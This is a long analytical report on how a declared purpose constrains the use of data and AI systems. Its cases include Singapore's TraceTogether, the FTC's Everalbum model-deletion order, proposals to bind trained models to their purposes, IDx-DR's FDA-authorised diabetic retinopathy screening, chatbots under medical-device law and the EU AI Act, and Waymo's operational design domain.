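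On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan (2021) answered in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for an investigation. Officials changed the privacy statement that afternoon. Balakrishnan later told parliament that enthusiasm for the technology had perhaps blindsided him (Malay Mail, 2021).

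The government admitted its error on 8 January in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), and announced a law to limit police access. Parliament passed the law on 2 February. It allowed the police to obtain the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and kidnapping. Ministers could not extend the list without going back to parliament. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) welcomed this limit but doubted how watertight the categories were. The law also obliged the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once it was no longer needed for the pandemic. According to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations*, the police had asked for TraceTogether data once by April 2022, over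 a murder in May 2020.

TraceTogether is often cited as a case of function creep, the extension of a system or dataset to uses beyond the original one, but it only partly fits. The police already had the power to obtain its data when the app came out, so the law allowed more uses than the government had declared. The public found this out in January 2021. The February law then narrowed the permitted uses and widened the declared ones until they roughly matched. Users had better legal protection in March 2021 than in March 2020, even if they trusted the programme less.

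TraceTogether logged encounters and did not use AI, but it shows that a health ministry can sincerely declare a narrow purpose while another part of the same government has the legal power to override it. A pharmacy chain that promises to use patients' messages only for repeat prescriptions could be in the same position if a court orders it to hand them over.

### What the disclosure did to use and trust

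Very few people left TraceTogether after the disclosure. In the following month, 350 users asked the government to delete their data and more than 390,000 people joined, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). Josephine Teo told parliament that about 5,900 users had left at their own request by April 2022 (*Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*, 2022). That is roughly one in 800 of the 4.7 million residents who had the app or its wearable token in February 2021.

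Few people left TraceTogether after the government broke its promise, but this doesn't show that those who stayed still trusted the government. It was making TraceTogether compulsory for entering shops, restaurants and schools, and had offered to relax social restrictions once 70% of the population had joined, so even people who felt betrayed had practical reasons to stay. The count of departures also excludes anyone who stayed enrolled but switched off Bluetooth.

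Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, came closer to measuring how people felt. They interviewed 4,097 patients and carers at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and asked for their main concerns about contact-tracing technology. They scored each answer by adding up the values of its positive and negative words in a standard word list. Average scores were lowest in January 2021. Of the 388 short phrases they drew from answers about data security in January and February, 64 mentioned the Criminal Procedure Code.

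This is decent evidence that people noticed the disclosure, but weaker evidence of how much they minded. Each person answered only once, so the study could not show whether anyone changed their mind. A word list like this probably also counts "criminal" as negative. If so, an answer that calmly mentioned criminal investigations would have lowered the average.

It is also unclear whether people objected to the police having the data or to learning about it late. Singh, the leader of the opposition, told parliament that a few Singaporeans would have accepted the exception for seven serious crimes if the government had stated it at the start. A few conversations cannot settle the question, but disclosing the exception then might have harmed the programme much less than the later correction did.

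People may behave differently when leaving is easy, as a dispute in England shows. In 2021 the health service planned to copy patients' records from family doctors into a central database for research and planning. Opting out of sharing data did not affect a patient's medical care, and more than a million people did so in June alone. The government postponed the scheme. The comparison with Singapore is rough, since the English patients were rejecting a proposal rather than reacting to a broken promise, and campaigners had urged them to act. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from Singapore's 350 requests that few people cared.

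### Contact tracing without a central record

TraceTogether also stored its log on the user's phone, and the data left the phone only if the user tested positive and shared it. But the government held a database linking the app's changing codes to mobile numbers, according to *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19* (2020), so when a patient shared the log, officials could identify everyone the patient had been near. In theory, they could also have tracked users by putting Bluetooth receivers in public places, though according to the paper there was no reason to think they did.

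European academics designed an alternative called DP-3T, and Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones in 2020. Each phone generates a random key every day and broadcasts short-lived codes derived from it. It also records the codes it receives from other phones. A user who tests positive can upload their own recent keys, but not the codes they have received. Every other phone downloads those keys, recomputes the codes and checks whether it has recorded any of them. The central server never receives a list of who met whom, so the police cannot demand one from the health ministry.

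Germany's official Corona-Warn-App ran on the Apple and Google system. Many restaurants used a separate check-in app called Luca, which stored encrypted records of visits that health offices could unlock. In late 2021 the police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who fell after leaving a restaurant. They had the local health office unlock the Luca records and contacted 21 possible witnesses, although German law forbade this use. The police could not have obtained comparable records from the Corona-Warn-App, because it was designed so that no office held any.

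Keeping data on the phone does not protect a user who can be forced to open it. *Enforcement of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Apps in a Common Law Jurisdiction* describes a Hong Kong bail hearing for a defendant who had broken a curfew and claimed to have lost track of time while chatting in a park. The magistrate demanded the records from the defendant's contact-tracing app and refused bail when the defendant could not provide them. Design faults can also expose the data. In 2021 the research firm AppCensus found that Android phones wrote contact-tracing codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Keeping the data private also prevents health officials from using the app to map an outbreak, because they cannot see who met whom.

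### Everalbum and the deletion of models

When a company uses people's data for a second purpose by training a model on it, deleting the data does not undo that use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, faced this problem with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. In 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. It later told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, this was true only in the European Union and three US states. Everyone else had the feature on by default and could not turn it off.

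Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition software for its other business, Paravision. Paravision sold the software to companies, but they were not given the photos. An Ever user would therefore have seen nothing unusual, and the practice became widely known only when NBC News reported it in 2019. The case is much like that of the forgotten test database at the Hungarian company Digi, except that Everalbum made something valuable from the data.

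The FTC proposed a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and finalized it that May. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, as it had promised but failed to do. It also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had taken from users' photos without their express consent. Finally, according to the JOLT Digest, the online digest of a Harvard law journal, it had to delete every model and algorithm it had developed "in any part" with biometric information from Ever users. Without that last requirement, the company could have deleted the photos and kept most of what it had gained from them.

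The order had a limited effect on Everalbum. It carried no fine, and Paravision said its newest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever users.

The FTC has since used the remedy against larger companies. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it ordered Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that staff had no right to review. Later that year it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from a face-recognition system for spotting shoplifters, and any algorithms developed from them, after false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers. The violations differed, and only some involved a second purpose. The remedy applies generally to models made from data that a company should not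 have had or should not have used in that way. It works best while the company still has the only copy of the model.

The Everalbum case rested on deception, which gives companies an incentive to describe their purposes vaguely. If the company had told users from the start that it might use their photos "to develop our products", the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The GDPR rejects such vague purposes, but a trained model may contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not cover it.

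### Binding a trained model to its purpose

A model can end up serving a harmful purpose without anyone having lied. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier start from a case in which researchers at a university hospital ask psychiatric patients to donate voice recordings and medical records. The patients agree because they want to improve treatment. The researchers remove everything that could identify them and train a model that detects depression from speech. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline, or to a company that screens job applicants. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Mühlhoff says that employers are already looking for such tools.

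In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on a dataset from elsewhere would have to show why the data was collected, even if it had since been anonymised. This second requirement would stop the insurer from buying the recordings instead of the model and training its own detector.

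They think the GDPR cannot restrict the model to the purpose the patients agreed to. The GDPR applies when the hospital trains the model, because training processes personal data. The finished model is a large set of numbers, and if nobody can recover the patients' data from it, it counts as anonymous and the hospital may copy or sell it freely. The GDPR applies again when an employer runs the model on an applicant's voice, but the applicant is a different person from the patients, so the original purpose does not carry over. The applicant can refuse consent, but will probably lose the chance of the job by doing so.

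The regulatory gap for transferred models may be narrower than this suggests. The EDPB's 2024 opinion holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so some transfers will fall under the GDPR. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the danger does not depend on whether the model is anonymous. A detector trained on patient data would work just as well on an applicant even if nobody could extract a patient's record from it. Better anonymisation therefore protects the people who gave their data, but not the people on whom the model is later used.

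The EU's AI Act regulates some final uses of AI by classing hiring systems as high-risk and banning emotion recognition at work, though it is debatable whether depression counts as an emotion. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* ("Regulating AI by binding models to purposes", Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier 2024) argues that regulating the final use is not enough, because that use can be almost impossible to prove. Its example is a model that predicts hepatitis B from social-media activity. An employer could build the model into a larger system that outputs only "invite" or "do not invite". The prediction would never appear on a screen or in a file, and a rejected applicant would have no way to find it. A regulator has a better chance of detecting the sale of the model than its effect on one applicant.

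Under the proposal, everyone who trains or reuses a model would check that its purpose fits the purpose of the data, and assess its other possible uses, including ones the developer does not intend. If any of those uses would be high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, possibly the European Commission's AI Office, which would list it in a public database. The hospital would therefore have to register its detector even though it only wants to treat patients.

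Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the scheme three aims. The first is accountability, since each developer or buyer in the chain would be responsible for keeping to the purpose. The second is supervision, because an authority would for the first time know which risky models exist and what they are for. The third is to limit collective harm, whereas data-protection law mainly gives people control over their own data. Patients who donate recordings in effect decide for every future job applicant, but they cannot consent on those applicants' behalf. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want a democratically accountable body to decide which purposes are acceptable.

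### Open weights, general models and useful second uses

Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say their rule would not forbid this. The developer would state a purpose that binds anyone who downloads the model. For models with high-risk second uses, the developer would need the authority's permission before publishing. The authority could instead require hosted access, where outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

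Experience with licences suggests that stating a purpose would do little by itself to prevent reuse. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised but could not withdraw the copy. Within days Meta widened the declared purpose too, announcing that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A law would be more effective than a licence, at least against an insurer with offices in the EU. But even in the EU, the employer who hides a hepatitis model inside a larger system could do the same with a downloaded one. Hosted access is the part of the proposal that changes the enforced scope, but it gives up much of what people value in open models.

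Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that a rule based on the developer's stated purpose breaks down for general-purpose models, which have no particular purpose. In the German article, they argue that the law should bind these models to particular purposes too where they pose a systemic risk, which would rule out such models being open to any purpose. Democratic processes would draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings.

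This is consistent, but it turns a targeted rule for depression detectors into a ban on the most widely used AI products in their present form. The narrower version, however, leaves recruiters an alternative. A general model that accepts audio can already comment on how a speaker sounds, so a recruiter could ask it whether an applicant seems depressed. Its answer may be less accurate than the hospital detector's, but a careless recruiter might not mind. If general models remain legal, controlling the specialised detector removes the best tool for the abuse but leaves a passable one. Preventing the abuse would still depend largely on rules about the final use, even though breaches are difficult to prove.

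Some second uses are good. For example, a charity that runs a crisis line might want to use the hospital's detector to help decide which callers to answer first. The patients agreed to research that would improve psychiatric treatment, and it is unclear whether a crisis line counts. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply to the general worry about innovation that basic research would itself be a valid purpose, so scientists could explore data without knowing what they would find. Using the resulting model in another field would need a new review.

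They leave open whether a new purpose must match the old one or only be compatible with it, and how hard that review would be depends on the answer. They consider the GDPR's compatibility factors too vague and prefer lists like those in the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records, which permits uses such as public-health monitoring and forbids others such as deciding who gets insurance. A list would block the insurer immediately and predictably, but it would allow the charity's use only if whoever wrote it had thought of crisis lines.

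They also argue that the restriction would help research, because patients are more willing to donate their data when they trust that it will be used only for its original purpose. Researchers can test parts of this claim, since it is about behaviour.

### Experiments that vary the purpose

In *Public Preferences About Secondary Uses of Electronic Health Information* (2013), David Grande, Nandita Mitra and colleagues asked 3,336 American adults to rate scenarios in which someone reused patients' health records. The scenarios varied the use (such as research or marketing), the user (such as a university hospital or a company) and how sensitive the information was. The use carried about 64% of the weight in people's ratings, the user 33% and the sensitivity 3%. People were more willing to share for research than for marketing. On these figures, telling patients what their data is for would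 reassure them much more than telling them it is not very sensitive.

Purpose also affected how willing people said they were to use COVID-19 apps. In *Apps Against the Spread* (2021), Christine Utz, Steffen Becker and colleagues described imaginary apps to about a thousand people in each of Germany, the United States and China, and asked how willing they would be to use them. The apps differed in purpose, among other features. In all three countries, people preferred apps for contact tracing to apps for enforcing quarantine. Overall acceptance was highest in China and lowest in the United States, so people in some countries accept the same stated purpose more readily than people in others.

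Neither experiment tested whether people believed the stated purpose, and there is reason to think many would not. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (2020), a survey repeated over several months, found that participants were more comfortable with health agencies receiving their data for contact tracing than with other parts of government receiving it. When the researchers asked about judges supervising access, 220 participants wrote negative comments, and 142 raised worries about the government sharing the data or using it for something else. A legal safeguard like the one Singapore later adopted would not have satisfied them.

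These studies also measured what people said about imaginary cases, and none of them concerned the reuse of a trained model. To measure how people react to a broken promise, researchers would have to give them a working app with a stated purpose, reveal a second use to half of them and see who stops using it. The participants would need to be free to stop, unlike TraceTogether's users.

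## Medical AI approved for one use, and general chatbots

Under medical device law, a product's declared purpose helps determine what its maker has to prove, whereas under data law a declared purpose limits what an organisation may do with information. In the United States, a product's intended use is the use its maker objectively intends, which regulators infer from labels, advertising and the maker's other statements and conduct. Software sold to detect disease is usually a medical device, and the company selling it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works for that use. The same software might not be a device if the company sold it to teach anatomy.

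IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, is intended only to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

### One disease, one group of patients, one camera

Under the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the software to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. They must photograph the retina with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the software returns one of two results: the patient should see an eye specialist, or should be tested again in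 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

The summary also lists what the software is not for. Doctors should not use it to diagnose diabetes, and patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease. People with diabetes may have a higher risk of glaucoma, another cause of blindness, and need a separate check for it.

The software enforces only part of this boundary, by checking the quality of the photographs before grading them. It cannot determine from its four images whether a patient had laser treatment last year, so the clinic has to turn away people outside the intended use.

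### The pivotal trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices across the United States in the first half of 2017. IDx, the company that made the software, paid for the study. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from accessing it or the results until the data were final.

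Staff at the practices, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retinas. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's result, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

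The researchers could compare the software's results with the readers' for 819 people. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of those 198. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. The targets, which the company had discussed with the FDA, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

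The software narrowly met its sensitivity target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target, and the formal test only had to rule out values below 75%. The software did better on severe disease and flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form. With so few cases, though, the true miss rate for that group could be as high as about 17% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

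### How the narrow use made the trial possible

Because the study covered one disease with a yes-or-no result, the researchers could define a correct answer before they started and calculate that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. When too few cases turned up, they recruited more people with high blood sugar and adjusted the specificity figure to allow for this. To get the same evidence for a chatbot covering 1,000 conditions, a company might need 149,000 patients with a confirmed disease, and specialists would have to agree on a reference standard for every condition.

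The narrow output also made mistakes less dangerous. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines them before treating anything. The 25 missed cases were more serious, because those patients might have waited a year for another test.

A narrow purpose did not make the software accurate, however. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference to the trial's stricter reference standard, its use of beginners to take the photographs, and its less selective choice of patients. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory result, it would have approved the software for the same purpose on much weaker evidence.

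### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

A doctor who follows the software's result without looking at the images cannot catch its errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer therefore accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The American Medical Association took the position in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures.

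Accepting liability gives the company a financial reason to keep the software accurate and to discourage clinics from using it on the wrong patients. The company can probably afford this because the software's use is narrow, so an insurer can estimate the cost of missing about one case in eight of a single disease. The company's liability helps the patient less, because the patient still has to discover that the software missed the disease and show that the delay caused harm.

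### Performance in other clinics

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. It could grade only 63.4% of them. For the rest, staff either could not get a photograph or got one that the software rejected. In the American trial, the software had graded 96.1% of the people for whom the Wisconsin readers had reached a verdict.

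Most of this gap probably comes from how the staff took the photographs. The German researchers did not let staff retake a rejected image or use drops to widen the pupil, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic without an eye doctor. In the American trial, staff could do both, and only 64.7% of participants had usable photographs at the first attempt, which is almost the German figure. Training also mattered. A medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

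The patients also differed, in that about half had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the American trial, and the hospital accepted people who already had eye disease. Among patients the software could grade, it detected 94.4% of severe cases. It rated the disease as worse than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41% of gradable patients and as milder in 4.8%. Some of the overestimates would not matter under the American rules, because rating a patient "mild" instead of "none" does not trigger a referral. Still, Hunfeld and colleagues concluded that a physician should supervise the system, which is hard to reconcile with calling it autonomous.

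Even the meaning of sensitivity can change between clinics. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for retinopathy needing referral was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The software and patients were the same, but the standards set different thresholds for disease.

Systems with nearly the same purpose also vary widely in accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Another team tested eight systems legally on sale in Europe on about 200,000 screening visits in London. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy people, but all eight detected at least 95.8% of the 1,978 cases of the most advanced disease. A patient who knows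 only that a system "screens for diabetic eye disease" cannot tell where it falls in these ranges.

### How many patients get the test

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but few patients with diabetes have had AI retinal imaging of any kind. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records from 62 US healthcare organisations, where doctors used AI retinal imaging for about 0.09% of patients with diabetes. The rate barely changed between 2021 and 2023, from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients, while the use of older forms of remote eye imaging nearly tripled.

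Other authorised medical AI was also rarely used. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked at insurance claims for about 16 million American adults from 2018 to 2023 and found that 8,272 had received any of the AI services they counted. Three quarters of the uses were of one type of product, which analyses heart scans.

These figures show that good evidence for a narrow use does not by itself lead people to rely on a system. They are weak evidence about trust, because the researchers whose work Hutton describes point to cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the test into a clinic's routine.

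### What general chatbots do when asked for a diagnosis

Anyone with a phone can ask a general chatbot about blurred vision, but no trial has established which patients or diseases it covers. Providers handle this mainly with disclaimers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that general-purpose models come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, and that the public increasingly does so anyway. When OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not meant for diagnosis or treatment, but it invited users to connect their medical records.

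Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024; final version 2025), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep models within such limits. They told two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, then gave them a range of medical scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device if a company sold it for that purpose.

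The models tested are now old, and newer ones generally follow instructions better. But a chatbot's enforced scope can still be wider than its declared one, as with the pharmacy assistant. IDx-DR, by contrast, cannot diagnose a stroke because it has no output for one.

Refusing to answer medical questions would not always be safer. Someone who describes a drooping face and slurred speech needs to be told to call an ambulance, and a chatbot that said only that it could not give medical advice might delay them. This makes it hard to set a good boundary for a system that the public already consults about all kinds of things.

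### The FDA's position

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the exemption's four conditions. The first excludes software that analyses medical images, so IDx-DR could never qualify. The software must also support a health care professional and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a chatbot that diagnoses patients directly would not qualify either.

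General chatbots are usually not regulated as medical devices. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 review, explains that language models can fall outside device rules if their developers did not design them for medical purposes. Device law therefore places the heaviest burden on developers that make the most specific claims. A company has to prove that its model can find retinopathy if it claims so, but may not have to if it claims only that the model can help with anything.

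The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most existing policy remains and that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation.

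The revision does not settle what to do about general chatbots. The FDA's commissioner presented it and new guidance on wellness products as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that the commissioner also said the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI. In the meantime, a disclaimer gives a developer only limited protection, since a product's claims or functions can still bring it under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

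### Whether specialised models are better

Recent evidence suggests that specialised AI systems are less accurate than general ones on written medical questions, which makes narrow approval a less useful signal. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two AI products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test had 1,000 items, some taken from medical exams and some with answers scored against doctors' criteria. The general models did better, and GPT-5 scored highest.

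One explanation is that general models already learn from vast amounts of medical text and benefit from larger development budgets. A clinical product may also run on an older general model. However, clinical products offer features that this test mostly did not measure, such as links to sources that a doctor can check.

High scores on written questions do not guarantee good results with patients. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and where they would seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used those models did so in fewer than 35%, and they chose the right level of care no more often than people who used whatever source they liked. Participants often left out important details or did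 not use the model's correct suggestion. The gap therefore arose in the conversation, which exam questions do not test. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

Consistency is another difference. When staff photographed 24 patients ten times each for IDx-DR's authorisation, 23 of the patients got the same result every time. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* (2026) found reports of models giving different answers to identical health questions. This evidence doesn't show how a current general model would compare with IDx-DR on retinal photographs, and it might do better. But a hospital that wanted to rely on the general model would need a trial much like the one in 2017, and another for the next disease.

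### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also starts from what a provider declares. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Many of the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for emergency patient triage and AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

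Providers of high-risk systems must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. The maker of a retinal test can foresee that a busy clinic will photograph a patient who already has retinopathy, so it has to assess that risk and warn about it rather than rely on the label alone.

The duties can also pass to a buyer that changes a system's purpose. If a hospital buys a general assistant for writing letters and then uses it to rank patients in the emergency department, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the Act treats the hospital as the provider. The hospital must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed before use. The original provider must cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

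General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or safety. No developer has to show under these rules that its model can recognise a stroke. The Act also places no duties on a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, because it does not cover personal use. Such questions from patients, the most common medical use of general chatbots, therefore fall largely outside the rules on high-risk systems.

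A company that builds a medical product on a general model faces a related problem under the EU's separate law on medical devices, which requires the maker to identify and control the risks of a defined product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of these models conflict with this approach, even after a company has adapted a model to one medical task. The adapted model can still produce outputs unrelated to that task, and the maker cannot list them all.

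The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Until then, European patients rely mainly on medical device law, under which IDx-DR already has the CE mark it needs for sale in the EU.

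### Uses and patients the approval leaves out

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR covers one version of the software, used with a particular camera by trained staff on adults like those in the trial. A change to any of these needs new evidence. The rival system EyeArt, for example, was cleared for one type of camera in 2020, and a later FDA clearance lists three. For a 2022 clearance of IDx-DR, the company ran the new version on images from the original trial and got nearly the same accuracy, according to Innolitics. This was a fair way to compare versions, but it could not show how the software would perform on new patients.

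Doctors in the United States may generally use an authorised device off-label, meaning outside its intended use. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested autonomous AI eye exams on young people with diabetes, although the system had no FDA clearance for anyone aged 21 or under. Every participant offered the AI exam completed it, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. An earlier study by the team had found a low risk of missed disease in this age group. A system may therefore benefit patients outside its approved use, and keeping strictly to the label would have denied these patients a useful test.

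The same result can mean something different in another population, even if the software is just as accurate. In the trial, about 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of the people the software flagged really had it. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about a third of those flagged would have it. If half the patients had the disease, as might happen in a specialist clinic, about one in eight of those cleared would still have it, compared with about one in 23 in the trial. Sensitivity and specificity often change with the population as well, so these figures could be too optimistic.

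The approval also does not cover any other disease visible in the photograph. In the trial, the software did not flag six people with a feature that can indicate glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. These were not errors, since the software was designed only to find diabetic retinopathy. US regulations require the device's labelling to warn against using it to screen for other conditions, but the labelling goes to the clinic. A patient who hears "negative, come back in 12 months" may well think her eyes are healthy and skip her glaucoma check, unless someone at the clinic tells her the test did not look for glaucoma.

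## Self-driving cars confined to set conditions

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. It is the counterpart to IDx-DR's approved use, but unlike IDx-DR, a car can check many of these limits with its sensors and a map.

Companies have applied such limits very differently. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that operate only where and when the company allows. Tesla's Autopilot assisted a human driver, who for years could turn it on even on roads Tesla said it was not intended for.

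### Where Waymo's cars may drive

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and in what conditions each company's cars may drive themselves. Under Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at any speed limit and any hour. They may drive in rain and fog, but need a human driver when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. A map sets the outer boundary, which the DMV extended in November 2025 to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

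This rules out very little except snow and places off the map. An earlier authorisation from the California DMV covered only parts of two counties, roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, rain and light fog. Some competitors still have such limits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* shows that Zoox may test driverless cars only in Foster City and one district of San Francisco, at no more than 45 mph, and that WeRide may test only by day. Waymo's cars still have the narrow job of carrying people and goods by road, but the conditions in which they do it are no longer narrow.

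Passengers do not need to know any of this, because they cannot order a ride to somewhere the service doesn't go. Waymo can also shrink the service area or suspend driving at certain hours or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside its limits during a trip, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over somewhere safe and stopping.

Stopping can cause harm. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some had sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the requests had piled up. The domain's rules about roads and weather did not exclude power cuts.

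### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about a third of them to the police.

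On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo counts every such crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

| Injury crashes, by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
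| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The smallest reduction is for rear-end crashes, which include those where someone else drives into the back of a Waymo. A careful driver can prevent only some of these crashes.

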